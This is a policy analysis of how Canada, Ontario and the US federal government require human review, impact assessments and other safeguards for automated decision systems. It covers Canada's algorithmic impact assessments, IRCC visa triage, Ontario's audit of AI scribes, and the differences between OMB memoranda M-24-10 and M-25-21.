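The department chooses the reviewers, who should normally have at least five years of relevant work experience, either technical or in a field such as ethics, privacy or public policy. They may come from universities, civil society organisations, companies or other parts of government. Levels II and III require at least one expert, and several experts can write a joint report. Level IV requires at least two independent reports.

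Reviewers begin by checking the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new AIA, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. If a reviewer finds hidden risks that move a system from Level II to Level III, the department has to return the final decision to a human officer.

The reviewers then look at the data, the model, the bias tests, the security and the department's plans for running the system. The department should give them a description of the points where people intervene and, where possible, the model itself. The reviewers do not have to reproduce the system's results. A reviewer could therefore approve a plan for human review without watching officers use the system. The guide also does not ask for a trial in which officers try to catch planted errors, though for a Level III system this would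 be among the most useful parts of a review.

The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. A review is most useful when there is a system to examine and still time to fix any problems. The final report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department writes a response, and the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program considers both documents before the launch. The department must publish the report or a plain-language summary.

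Reviewers cannot veto a system. The department may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons, which the guide encourages but does not require it to publish. So a reviewer can write that officers have too little time to check the output, and the department can still launch the system. Publication is then the main pressure on the department, and a summary puts less pressure on it than the full report would because the department writes the summary itself, though it must consult the reviewer.

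The reviewers are also not fully independent, because the department selects them and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest, tells reviewers to disclose their ties to the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. These precautions are sensible, but a reviewer who wants more government work still has a reason to be lenient. Having the Secretariat assign reviewers from a common list would remove much of this problem at little cost.

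The 2023 text also let a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The 2024 draft removed this option, which was an improvement because journal referees judge whether research is sound and have little reason to ask whether claimants can understand their refusal letters.

### Can the final decision be a formality?

Automation bias can turn the rule at Levels III and IV into a formality, since an officer who accepts every recommendation still makes every final decision. The FRA, the European Union's agency for fundamental rights, gives a similar warning and concludes that human oversight needs other safeguards too. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes oversight as active work in which people assess a system's outputs and intervene where necessary.

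The 2023 text does not guarantee this kind of work. It sets no minimum time per case, does not limit an officer's workload and does not require officers to open the file before agreeing with the system. The required training would help an officer who has twenty minutes for a claim more than an officer who has two minutes.

Canada's best safeguard against token human review is the directive's wide scope. The directive also covers partial automation, so a department cannot escape the AIA, the bias tests or the duty to explain by adding an officer who approves everything. This avoids a flaw that critics see in the British statute, which they say rewards token involvement. The wide scope does not make officers more careful, but the other protections still apply when officers are careless.

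The 2024 draft would also have defined the officer's task more clearly. At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's decisions or recommendations for "accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. An auditor who found officers accepting recommendations without reading them could then cite a specific duty the department had failed to meet. Under the 2023 wording, the department could reply that a human had made the decision and that this was all the rule required.

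Records of overrides would help to reveal the problem, but only if the department also checks a sample of the recommendations independently. Suppose officers receive 1,000 recommendations to refuse a claim and override 5 of them. This could mean that the system is excellent or that the officers are not checking. If a separate team examines a random sample of 100 of the original recommendations and finds 8 errors, there are probably about 80 errors in the full set. The officers can have caught at most 5 of them, or about 6%.

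Recording overrides can also discourage them if an officer has to write a paragraph to disagree with the system but can agree with one click. A department could avoid this by asking for a short reason in both cases, or by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements. The AIA already gives mitigation points for logging overrides, and it could give points for either of these steps as well.

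## How well have Canadian departments complied?

By the end of March 2026, seven years after the directive took effect, Canadian departments had published at least 28 Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs). The government's public register of AI systems does not show how many systems needed an AIA, so it cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate. There is less evidence on human review. Departments publish where an officer takes part in a decision, but the documents discussed below do not show how often officers disagree with the software.

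### The published assessments

Departments publish their AIAs on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. Bitar and colleagues, who worked on the directive at the Treasury Board, counted five in about 2022. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 in August 2024.

At least six more assessments have appeared since then. The Canada Border Services Agency released one in November 2024 for a reporting app that uses facial recognition. Employment and Social Development Canada (2025) assessed a tool for inspecting employers of temporary foreign workers, and later one that summarises employers' applications to hire them. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (2025), or IRCC, assessed a tool for study permit extensions and a facial recognition system for passports. The newest assessment, which the Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) dates to 27 March 2026,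 is for a virtual assistant that helps staff handle public servants' pay cases. The total is therefore at least 28 if no department has withdrawn an assessment.

The table groups 23 of them by department.

| Department | Assessments | What the systems help with |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada | 10 | Visitor visas, visitor records, two kinds of work permit, study permit extensions, spouses in Canada, spouses overseas, privately sponsored refugees, emergency travel from Ukraine, passports |
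| Employment and Social Development Canada | 5 | Employment insurance (two tools), employer inspections, applications to hire foreign workers, student loan repayment |
| Public Services and Procurement Canada | 2 | Public servants' pay |
| Veterans Affairs Canada | 2 | Disability benefits, mental health benefits |
| Canada Border Services Agency | 1 | Remote reporting by smartphone |
| Public Health Agency of Canada | 1 | Proof of vaccination at the border |
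| Transport Canada | 1 | Screening air cargo before loading |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | 1 | Hiring |

IRCC's share of published AIAs has hardly changed since 2024, when the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* put it at nearly half. The share is probably high both because IRCC automates more decisions than other departments and because it is more careful about the paperwork. It handles huge numbers of similar applications, and lawyers and journalists watch it closely.

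The portal's search results show who published an assessment and when, but not its impact level, so counting assessments by level requires opening each file. Seven of IRCC's assessments, one from Public Services and Procurement Canada and one of the two for employment insurance are Level II. The other employment insurance tool is Level I. None of these ten systems is at Level III or IV, where a human must make the final decision. However, these ten are a poor guide to the levels of the other 13, which include tools for disability benefits and face matching.

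The count is also a poor measure of whether departments keep their assessments up to date, as the directive requires. Nine assessments from four departments have modification dates between 20 and 22 November 2024. Four departments are unlikely to have reassessed nine systems in the same three days, so somebody probably edited the portal's records in bulk. Some assessments also remain on the portal after their systems have gone out of use. The Public Health Agency of Canada (2021) assessment of the ArriveCAN vaccination check is still there, although travellers stopped needing proof of vaccination in 2022.

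### Why the AI register gives no compliance rate

In November 2025 the government launched its first register of AI systems across the federal public service. It lists 409 systems in 42 institutions. Shafqat Ali, President of the Treasury Board, called the register an important step in building public trust (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

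The register and the directive cover different things, so the ratio of 28 assessments to 409 registered systems, about 7%, is not a compliance rate.

The register covers AI of any kind, including translation software, legal research tools and chatbots that help staff search documents, but the directive covers only systems that make or help make administrative decisions. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) report that only 39% of the registered systems, or about 160, were in production, and departments were still developing 44%. A department does not have to publish an AIA until just before a system goes into production. Some registered systems are outside the directive altogether. The Canada Revenue Agency, for instance, registered a tool that looks for fraudulent transactions, but the agency is exempt.

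The directive also covers some systems that follow fixed rules. Many people would not call these systems AI, so they may not belong in an AI register. Several of IRCC's published assessments are for systems of this kind.

Das and colleagues classify 86% of the 409 systems as intended for government employees. These systems can still need an AIA, because the category would include a tool that a visa officer uses to decide an application. Use of personal information is a slightly better guide, since a decision about a person nearly always requires information about that person. About 21% of the systems, fewer than 90, use personal information, and roughly another 100 entries do not specify their data. The number of systems that need an AIA is therefore probably much closer to 90 than to 409, and it may be below 90 because some of those systems are in development or exempt. This is a guess,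 partly because the directive also covers decisions about businesses.

Das and colleagues cite a lower figure from the Starling Centre at Western University, which found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. This figure also measures compliance only if the directive applied to all 303 tools. Four percent of 303 is about 12 tools, but the World Privacy Forum had already counted 22 assessments by August 2024. The Starling Centre may have counted earlier or tracked a different set of tools.

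The register also cannot serve as an independent check on departments that avoid the directive. The OECD describes the current version as a "minimum viable product", which the government assembled from existing sources such as AIAs, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A department that never assessed a system and never had to answer questions about it could easily be missing from the register too. The government has more than 200 departments and agencies, and some of the other 160 or so must use AI.

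Much of this could be fixed with one extra column, where the department would state whether the directive applies to each system and either link to the AIA or explain why the directive does not apply. Anyone could then calculate a compliance rate, and a journalist who doubted a department's reason could ask about it.

### What the register omits about the people who use the systems

Das and colleagues made the most thorough study of the register so far. They downloaded all 409 entries and counted how many systems were in use, who built them, who used them and whether they drew on personal information. They also read the descriptions and sorted their findings under three headings from an existing framework for studying algorithms in government: the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it and the discretion of the people who use it. They treated recurring omissions as findings too.

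The entries are most informative about what a system can do, who supplied it and what it should achieve, usually faster work or smaller backlogs. Departments developed 43% of the systems themselves and obtained 38% from outside vendors, including 46 from Microsoft.

The register entries contain much less about discretion. The most worrying example in the study is SSAName3, the border agency's name-matching tool. It searches for travellers and goods that may pose a high risk, ranks the matches and produces security flags. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet Das and colleagues could not tell from the entry whether an officer may ignore a flag or has to act on it. The difference matters to a traveller who shares a name with a suspect. If the flag is only advice, an officer who notices a different date of birth on the passport can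 let the traveller through, but the officer cannot prevent a search that the flag makes mandatory.

Some entries are clearer. The agency's security screening tool highlights areas of concern and leaves the final decision to officers. But knowing that an officer decides does not explain how the software affects the decision. Das and colleagues argue that sorting and flagging tools shape decisions early by determining which files get attention.

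Departments also rarely explain in their entries how they teach officers to interpret a system's results, even for medical assessments and security screening. An officer who uses a risk score needs to know what a score of 80 means, which kinds of case the system handles badly and when to distrust it.

The descriptions of uncertainty vary more. Departments label some tools as pilots or experiments, including two legal research products that Justice Canada was comparing with its lawyers' usual methods. Other entries make a system sound dependable without describing its errors. For example, the entry for a tool that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers refers to what happens "when certain criteria are met" but does not explain what the tool does with a blurred photograph or a good forgery. Still other entries do not mention limits or errors at all, although their systems classify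 or summarise things and will sometimes get them wrong.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can find out that a system exists but can't learn enough to challenge what it does to them. This is a fair description of the entries, but it doesn't show that departments break the rules. The register has fields for a system's name, users, status, capabilities, data, results and supplier, but none for human review, training or error rates. A department can therefore complete every field and still leave all three out, so the blame lies mainly with whoever chose the fields.

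The study has other limits. The authors acknowledge that they did not observe officers at work, so officers may be trained even if an entry does not mention it. They also do not count how many entries omit training. One author did the initial coding and all four settled disagreements by discussion, without calculating how often independent coders would have agreed. That is normal for interpretive research, but it makes the conclusions about what the entries emphasize or omit less reliable than the percentages. The authors also suggest that the small number of completed AIAs in the register reflects a gap between the directive and practice. That may be true, but most registered systems probably do not need an AIA.

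The government can reply that it released an early version of the register to gather feedback, and that details of human review belong in the AIA and the peer review. This is a reasonable answer when a system's AIA has been published, but otherwise the register entry may be all the information the public gets.

### What the Treasury Board's own staff found

The third review of the directive, a staff paper by Bitar and colleagues, contains a frank account of the directive's early years. It includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the government's official view.

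Bitar and colleagues offered several explanations for the low number of assessments. The directive applied only to systems that departments had developed or bought since April 2020. The pandemic had pulled staff onto other work. And many institutions might not have known about the directive, or about which systems it covered. Five assessments would be full compliance if departments had launched only five new systems, but if departments had not heard of the directive, some were probably breaking it. Bitar and colleagues did not estimate how much each explanation mattered.

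Elsewhere, the paper cites the small number of published AIAs as evidence that departments had been slow to adopt automated decision-making. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that departments assess all their systems, and whether they do is in doubt.

Bitar and colleagues also found that the directive's wording had confused departments. It applied to systems that "recommend or make" a decision, and some readers concluded that the directive did not cover systems with a smaller role. The Treasury Board had meant to include any system that could influence a decision, even one that only recognised text in a client's documents, so a department could have skipped an assessment in good faith. Bitar and colleagues proposed replacing "recommend" with a broader word such as "support", and the current guidance on scope follows their reading.

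Journalists had reported that a federal campaign to recruit more diverse executives used automated systems to shortlist candidates from behavioural assessments. The campaign did not break the directive's rules because they did not cover internal services, such as hiring, until 2023. In February 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2024) published an assessment of its own hiring pilot, which used a product called Knockri.

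At the time of the review, the Treasury Board had never disciplined anyone under the directive. The possible consequences of non-compliance range from training and advice to, in serious cases, financial penalties for officials and limits on an institution's powers. The lack of discipline could mean that every department complied or that nobody checked. The second explanation seems more likely, because only five assessments had been published and confusion about the directive's scope was widespread.

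The small team in charge had little time to check compliance. The directive required a review every six months, but the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to complete. Reviews could therefore overlap, which left staff less time to tell departments about the rules and help them comply. The staff recommended a review every two years instead. The fourth review reached public consultation 19 months after the 2023 amendments, so reviews have in practice slowed to about the recommended pace.

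The Senate's human rights committee studied AI between February and May 2026. The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists "the absence of meaningful accountability mechanisms" among its concerns. The study covered jobs, schools and workplace surveillance as well as public services, so it is better evidence of political concern about AI than of departments' compliance with the directive.

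### Who decides a visa application?

Immigration is the clearest example of how departments divide work between software and officers, because IRCC describes its tools publicly. A mistake in an immigration decision can keep a family apart.

In the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, IRCC lists nine models that automate part of a decision. The one for visitor visas from overseas works as follows:

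1. The software sorts applications into routine and non-routine ones, using rules that officers wrote and patterns that IRCC found by analysing data.
2. If an application is routine, the software approves the applicant's eligibility. Eligibility covers the conditions of the visa itself, such as having enough money for the trip and being likely to leave at the end of it.
3. An officer checks whether the applicant is admissible, which mostly means looking for security, criminal or health reasons to keep the person out. The officer then makes the final decision.
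4. If an application is not routine, the software sorts it by complexity and sends it to an officer, who assesses both eligibility and admissibility.

IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) cites as a simple case certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. Suppose that two sisters in Manila with similar lives apply to attend the same wedding in Toronto. One visited Canada in 2019 and the other has never travelled. The software may approve the first sister's eligibility within moments, and an officer then checks only her admissibility. The second sister must wait for an officer to examine her savings, job and reasons for going home.

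All nine of IRCC's models can only approve applications, so any refusal has to come from an officer. IRCC deserves credit for this valuable protection. With seven of the models, an officer also makes the final decision on every application, including the successful ones.

The other two can approve some applications without an officer. One handled emergency travel from Ukraine, and IRCC completed an AIA for it. The other handles the electronic travel authorization, which most visitors who do not need a visa must get before they fly to Canada. IRCC built that system before the requirement existed, so it did not assess it. The directive allows this, but as a result one of the department's most fully automated decisions has no published assessment.

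IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) dates the Level II assessment of the visa triage tool to 21 January 2022. IRCC keeps an officer in charge of the final decision, which is more than the directive requires at that level.

### How much do visa officers rely on the software?

IRCC's descriptions show where officers make decisions, but they don't include figures on how often an officer rejects an application after the software has approved its eligibility. They also don't compare refusal rates for similar applicants whom the software sorted differently. Without these figures, outsiders can only reason about where reliance on the software is likely to cause problems.

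For routine applications, officers rely on the software by design. The officer who approves the sister with the earlier visit is responsible for the final decision but has not had to judge whether she is eligible. If the software is wrong about her, the officer may have no reason to notice, and she has no reason to complain. IRCC presumably accepts this risk because these applicants have a good record. Doing so gives officers much more time for harder files.

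The risk to the other sister is less obvious. Nobody has recommended refusing her, but an officer who knows that the software treated her application as complex may see the label as a warning, look for a problem and so be more likely to find one. IRCC says that triage only assigns work and does not recommend a decision. That would fully answer the concern if officers could not see the label or infer it from their queue.

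Using earlier approvals as a sign of a simple case also lets old decisions affect new applications. If officers in 2018 were too strict with applicants from one country, fewer people from that country have an approval on file today, so fewer of them will get the quick route, even if no officer working now is biased.

IRCC could measure both effects fairly cheaply. It could give officers a random sample of routine applications to assess in full, without showing them the software's approval, and count how often they disagreed with it. It could also hide the complexity label on a random sample of the other applications and see whether the refusal rate changed. The results would be more informative than a description of the process, and publishing them would not reveal the rules IRCC wants to keep secret.

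### Which immigration tools need an assessment?

IRCC lists nine triage tools separately from its decision models and marks four of them as not needing an AIA. These four sort study permit applications, visitor visa applications from people already in Canada, applications from seasonal farm workers, and work permit applications under a scheme for skilled workers. IRCC says a tool needs an assessment only if it recommends or makes a decision about a client. The triage tools that have an AIA are part of a larger model that also approves eligibility.

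This explanation uses the narrow wording that the third review identified as a source of confusion. IRCC also says that officers developed the rules for all four tools, and the directive can cover such rules even when they are fixed. IRCC may still be right that the tools fall outside the directive. A tool that sends French applications to officers who read French involves no real judgment, and some of the tools may be old enough to be exempt. But if the study permit tool separates applications that officers expect to be easy from those they expect to be difficult, it is hard to see why the directive would not apply. IRCC could settle the matter by publishing a sentence or two explaining each exemption.

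Chinook is a spreadsheet-based tool that officers use to process visas and permits, and immigration lawyers have criticised it for years. Das and colleagues could not find it in the federal register under that name, and were unsure whether the government had left it out or described it differently. Even if the register does describe it, people cannot find it by searching for "Chinook".

IRCC does include a tool of this kind on its web page. It describes a processing aid that saves officers time by gathering application information into one spreadsheet, and says that the tool uses no rules and does not sort applications or recommend decisions. On that description, the tool is clerical and the directive would not cover it, but IRCC still lists an AIA for it as in progress. That is the cautious choice, because the layout of a spreadsheet can affect a decision even when the software recommends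 nothing. For example, an officer who sees an applicant's income and travel history in the spreadsheet may never open the letter that explains them.

### What auditors found in Ontario

None of the federal evidence above comes from an audit. Researchers and lawyers mostly rely on what departments choose to publish, while auditors can demand internal records and test projects themselves. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows how much difference these powers make. It covers a provincial government with its own AI directive, so it is not evidence that federal departments have the same faults, although the two governments buy similar products and face similar temptations.

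Some of the most serious findings of the audit, which covered January to November 2025, concern testing. Ontario had bought a facial recognition system to verify people's identities before they use government services online. The provincial directive calls for systems trained and tested on representative data. In 2022 the vendor had tested the product on 214 people, a group its own report described as too small. A 2023 test of the system's ability to detect fake faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. Auditors learned this from the vendor's reports, which the responsible ministry had not challenged. The ministry also had no plan for better tests.

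The ministry accepted the auditors' recommendation. It said it had since planned a gradual launch with more diverse test users, and that people would be able to verify their identity in other ways, including in person. The Auditor General has not yet checked these statements and plans to follow up in two years.

The auditors also examined AI scribes, which listen to a conversation between a doctor and a patient and write the medical notes. These do not make administrative decisions, but they depend on human review in much the same way as a system that summarises a benefit claim. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors after giving each the same two simulated recordings. Medical professionals then compared the notes with the conversations:

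- Notes from 12 of the 20 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Nine systems invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a finding that there were "no masses".
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Supply Ontario approved all 20, although each made at least one kind of error. The accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of the 530 points in its scoring, or about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor needed 371 points and could have reached 407 even with zeros for accuracy, security and bias controls.

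With software this unreliable, the doctor's review is the main protection for the patient. OntarioMD, an organisation that helps doctors use digital tools, had told doctors to check the notes, but the systems did not require them to confirm that they had done so. The auditors recommended requiring this confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to explore with vendors whether future contracts could include it. This would be a modest improvement, because a busy doctor could still confirm a note without reading it.

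Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight in future purchases, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave them enough. It did agree to set minimum scores, which is arguably the more important change, because even if accuracy had a high weight, a vendor could still make up for poor notes with points for its location.

Ontario's government launched an optional course on the responsible use of AI in January 2024, but only 1,800 of its 55,000 staff (3%) had completed it by August 2025. In one five-month period, 12,000 staff visited about 400 AI websites, 244 of which a security tool rated as unsafe. The ministry said it had blocked high-risk sites since the audit and was working out how to ensure that everyone takes the training.

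Ontario also had a procedure for approving AI projects but had not yet decided who would track them after approval, or how. The federal directive goes further by requiring monitoring after launch. To check whether departments do this, an auditor could start with the 28 published assessments, pick those in which departments promised to log overrides, and ask to see the logs.

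## What do the US memoranda require of agencies?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires US agencies to apply seven safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. Unlike Canada, the United States does not use a scored questionnaire or set an impact level at which an official must make the final decision. Each agency judges for itself whether a use meets the definition of high-impact, so the wording of that definition helps determine which uses the safeguards cover.

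OMB's role comes from Congress as well as the president. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) was based on that Act, a second statute and an executive order by President Biden. Its 2025 replacement, M-25-21, cites the same two statutes and an order by President Trump. A new administration can therefore rewrite the safeguards, but it probably cannot leave agencies without any memorandum unless Congress changes the law.

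Under both memoranda, each agency has a Chief AI Officer, who keeps the agency's use case inventory, oversees the safeguards and can waive them. Agencies send the inventory to OMB and publish it every year, and they publish a compliance plan every two years. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their individual uses. In 2024 OMB required agencies to publish totals for unlisted uses, including how many affected rights or safety, but M-25-21 does not.

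### Which uses count as high-impact?

M-24-10 defined two categories of AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organisation with a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on civil rights or privacy, equal opportunities in areas such as housing and jobs, or access to critical government services. AI was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. M-25-21 merges the two categories into high-impact AI and keeps much the same test, but no longer lists the environment.

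Neither memorandum defines "principal basis". The term clearly covers a model that refuses loans without anyone looking at the applications, but not software that corrects the spelling in a refusal letter. It is harder to tell whether it covers a recommendation that an official considers and usually accepts. The wording is "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. Human oversight alone does not take a use out of the category, but the Office of Management and Budget accepts that AI can play a part in a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the result.

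To make the test easier to apply, OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact. The 2025 list has 15 entries, including medical diagnosis, risk assessments in policing and immigration, decisions about benefits, fraud detection, and federal hiring and firing. The 2024 lists had 14 entries for safety and 14 for rights. They also included detecting people's emotions, predicting students' results, choosing whom to audit, and recommending who should have custody of a child. OMB no longer presumes that these uses are high-impact, but an agency must still treat them as high-impact if they meet the definition.

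OMB also changed what triggers the presumption. In 2024 it applied if AI would "control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. Since 2025 it has applied only if the AI is already a principal basis for a decision. This is close to circular, because whether the AI is a principal basis is usually the point in dispute. An agency with an influential recommendation tool, which had to rebut the presumption under the 2024 memorandum, can now argue that the presumption does not apply.

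Rebutting the presumption has become easier too. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could rebut it, based on a documented risk assessment of the particular system, and had to send OMB the evidence within 30 days. Under M-25-21, any "appropriate agency official" can do so by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing. The memo's main text requires agencies to give OMB these determinations on request, while a table at the end requires agencies to report them directly. Agencies must still publish a summary of and justification for each determination, which gives outsiders some chance to object.

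### Can human review take a tool outside the rules?

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, issued guidance on whether AI used in hiring is high-impact. The guidance concludes that AI for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants and checking files before an offer is usually not high-impact, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports. OPM's blog post *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* complained that hiring took 87 days on average and that agencies were "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

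OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision. The official's own review then justifies the decision. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not exempt the tool.

If a hiring manager reads all 40 applications, chooses five people, and then finds that the software picked the same five, the software had little effect on the decision. But if the manager reads only the five applications the software recommends, the manager may review them thoroughly and never learn that the software rejected the best candidate.

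Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. He objected most to its treatment of tools that evaluate individual job applicants. Agencies need not apply the safeguards to these tools, even though the tools' summaries and recommendations are likely to affect who gets the job. He also said that several agencies had used similar reasoning in their inventories.

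His objection is persuasive because the exemption removes the safeguards that would show whether officials review the output properly. Under M-25-21, an agency that relies on independent review does not have to train the reviewers, monitor the tool or test it before use. British data protection law creates a similar incentive. OPM could keep its interpretation and still ask agencies for evidence, such as a sample of cases in which officials assessed the applicants before seeing the software's recommendation.

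### The seven minimum practices

Under the first practice, the agency must test the AI before using it, identify its expected benefits and plan how to reduce its risks. If a vendor will not share its code or data, the agency must test the product from outside, for instance by querying it and examining the answers.

The second is an impact assessment, which the agency must complete before launch and update over time. It covers the AI's purpose, data quality, costs and savings, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official who accepts the risk signs it after seeing the reviewer's comments. Unlike Canada's assessment, it produces no score that can automatically trigger stronger safeguards, but this also means the official cannot justify accepting the risk by citing a score just below a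 threshold. Neither US memorandum requires agencies to publish these assessments.

The third practice is ongoing monitoring after launch. Agencies must test the system and have people review it periodically, "where feasible", to find harmful effects and changes in its data or use. These reviewers examine the system as a whole, so they may never look at an individual's case.

The other four practices concern the people who use the system or are affected by its results. Agencies must document how they carry out all seven practices and be ready to report to OMB, but OMB does not list the proof it expects. The last column of the table gives the minimum proof that the wording seems to require.

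| Practice | Operative words in M-25-21 | What an agency should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator training | Operators must be able to "interpret and act on the AI's output and manage associated risks" | Periodic training on this particular system, and some check of how operators use it |
| Human oversight and intervention | "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases" | Who oversees the system, how that person can stop an error and who answers for the result |
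| Remedies or appeals | "a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate" | A way for people to get their case in front of a human, and how long this takes |
| Public feedback | "an option for end users and the public to submit feedback", where appropriate | A way to comment on the system, and how the agency uses the comments |

OMB requires "suitable" oversight but does not explain what "suitable" means. An agency could use the term whether an officer approves every decision or a supervisor checks a weekly chart of error rates, though only the officer could stop a wrong decision before it reached anyone. OMB also asks for a fail-safe "when practicable". In a benefits system, a good fail-safe would be to keep paying a claimant until an official had looked at the case.

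The appeal requirement is more concrete, but OMB sets no deadline and does not require a new reviewer. The British regulator states in its guidance that the reviewer must be able to change the decision, but OMB does not. Agencies may use their existing appeals processes, which saves money and spares people a second set of forms. But a reviewer who is used to checking an official's written reasons may not know how to check a risk score, so the agency would have to train appeal reviewers as well as the staff who use the tool every day.

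Public feedback is the least useful of the four for someone with an urgent problem, because a comment might lead the agency to fix the system later but will not restore that person's benefit quickly.

Contracts affect whether reviewers can do their work. Both memoranda encourage agencies to document the known limitations of the AI they buy and how it is meant to work. An officer who knows that a product reads handwriting badly can check the handwritten forms, and an agency that knows what data a product uses can better explain its decisions. These procurement provisions are only recommendations, and M-25-21 adds "where practicable".

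### What OMB kept, narrowed and dropped in 2025

The table compares the safeguards in the two memoranda. For M-24-10, it includes the extra practices for rights-impacting AI, because most decisions about individuals fell into that category.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Realistic tests had to show that the AI would bring its benefits and that its risks were under control | Tests, plus a plan to reduce risks | Narrowed |
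| Independent check | A reviewer from outside the development team | The same | Kept |
| Costs and responsibility | No required cost analysis or signature | A cost analysis and a signature accepting the risk | Added |
| Monitoring | A review at least once a year and after major changes, with new tests | Periodic review where feasible | Narrowed |
| Operator training | Had to deal with automation bias | Must cover the AI's output and its risks | Narrowed |
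| Human oversight | Agencies had to identify decisions that the AI could not make without additional oversight | Oversight "suitable" for the use | Narrowed |
| Appeal | Human reconsideration where practicable, and another form of human oversight where an appeal was impossible | Human review and appeal when appropriate | Kept, without the substitute |
| Public input | Agencies had to consult affected communities | Agencies must offer a way to send feedback | Narrowed |
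| Notice to affected people | When they used the service, and again after an adverse decision | No general duty | Dropped |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped |
| Discrimination | Agencies had to measure disparities between groups, reduce harmful ones and stop if they could not prevent unlawful discrimination | Agencies must describe relevant data and possible effects, and monitor for breaches of civil rights law | Narrowed |

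One change gives people slightly more protection. In 2024 the appeal requirement covered only rights-impacting AI, and it now covers all high-impact AI.

M-25-21 keeps the appeal that M-24-10 required but drops the notice, and this loss matters most for human review. Under M-24-10, an agency had to tell people when a service they used relied on AI and was likely to affect them, if possible before the AI took any significant action. If the AI led to an adverse decision, the agency also had to tell the person so, provide a way to contact the agency and explain any right of appeal. Someone who does not know that software contributed to the refusal of her claim can still appeal under the ordinary rules, but she has no reason to ask about the software's output.

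M-24-10 required agencies to follow their existing duties to explain decisions, but did not create a general right to an explanation. In a footnote, OMB suggested describing the data behind a decision and the design of the AI, with fuller explanations for riskier decisions. It accepted that it might be impossible to explain exactly how a machine learning system reached a decision. M-25-21 has no comparable advice. Neither memorandum overrides other laws that may require an agency to give reasons.

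The opt-out applied only where a human alternative was practicable, and it did not cover AI used solely for fraud detection, cybersecurity or criminal investigations. A Chief AI Officer could also waive it if the human alternative would be less fair or the opt-out would cause the agency undue hardship. Even so, an applicant who distrusted a face-matching system might have been able to show a passport to a clerk instead. Under M-25-21, the agency may offer that choice but does not have to.

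M-24-10 required agencies to compare a model's accuracy across demographic groups and to check whether seemingly neutral data, such as a postcode, stood in for a protected characteristic such as race. M-25-21 drops these explicit requirements. Civil rights law still applies, and the impact assessment must still describe any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination. But an agency can now describe its data accurately, find no obvious problem and never calculate whether the model makes more mistakes about older applicants than younger ones.

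OMB defends the shorter list by arguing that unnecessary requirements keep useful AI away from the public. This is fair for some of the 2024 duties, since consulting communities takes months and an opt-out means paying staff to run a second process. But it is a poor reason to drop notice after an adverse decision, because giving notice would often need only another sentence in a letter the agency was already sending.

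### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

A Chief AI Officer can waive one or more practices for a particular system if following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must assess the risks of that system, put the decision in writing and report it to OMB within 30 days. Each year the officer must certify that the waiver is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary with the justification. These rules hardly changed in 2025.

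The rules for rebutting the presumption did change. Waiving even one safeguard requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, a risk assessment and one of the two grounds. But a less senior official can remove all seven safeguards by determining in a written note that the use is not high-impact. An agency that finds one safeguard difficult therefore has a reason to reconsider whether the tool is high-impact at all. OMB could remove this incentive by requiring the same evidence for both decisions, as it did in 2024.

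M-24-10 gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to comply and let them ask OMB for up to one more year. M-25-21 then gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, so an agency that missed the first deadline got another 16 months. If a high-impact use does not comply and the agency has no waiver, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". It does not have to shut down the whole system, so a benefits office could switch off a risk score and keep processing claims.

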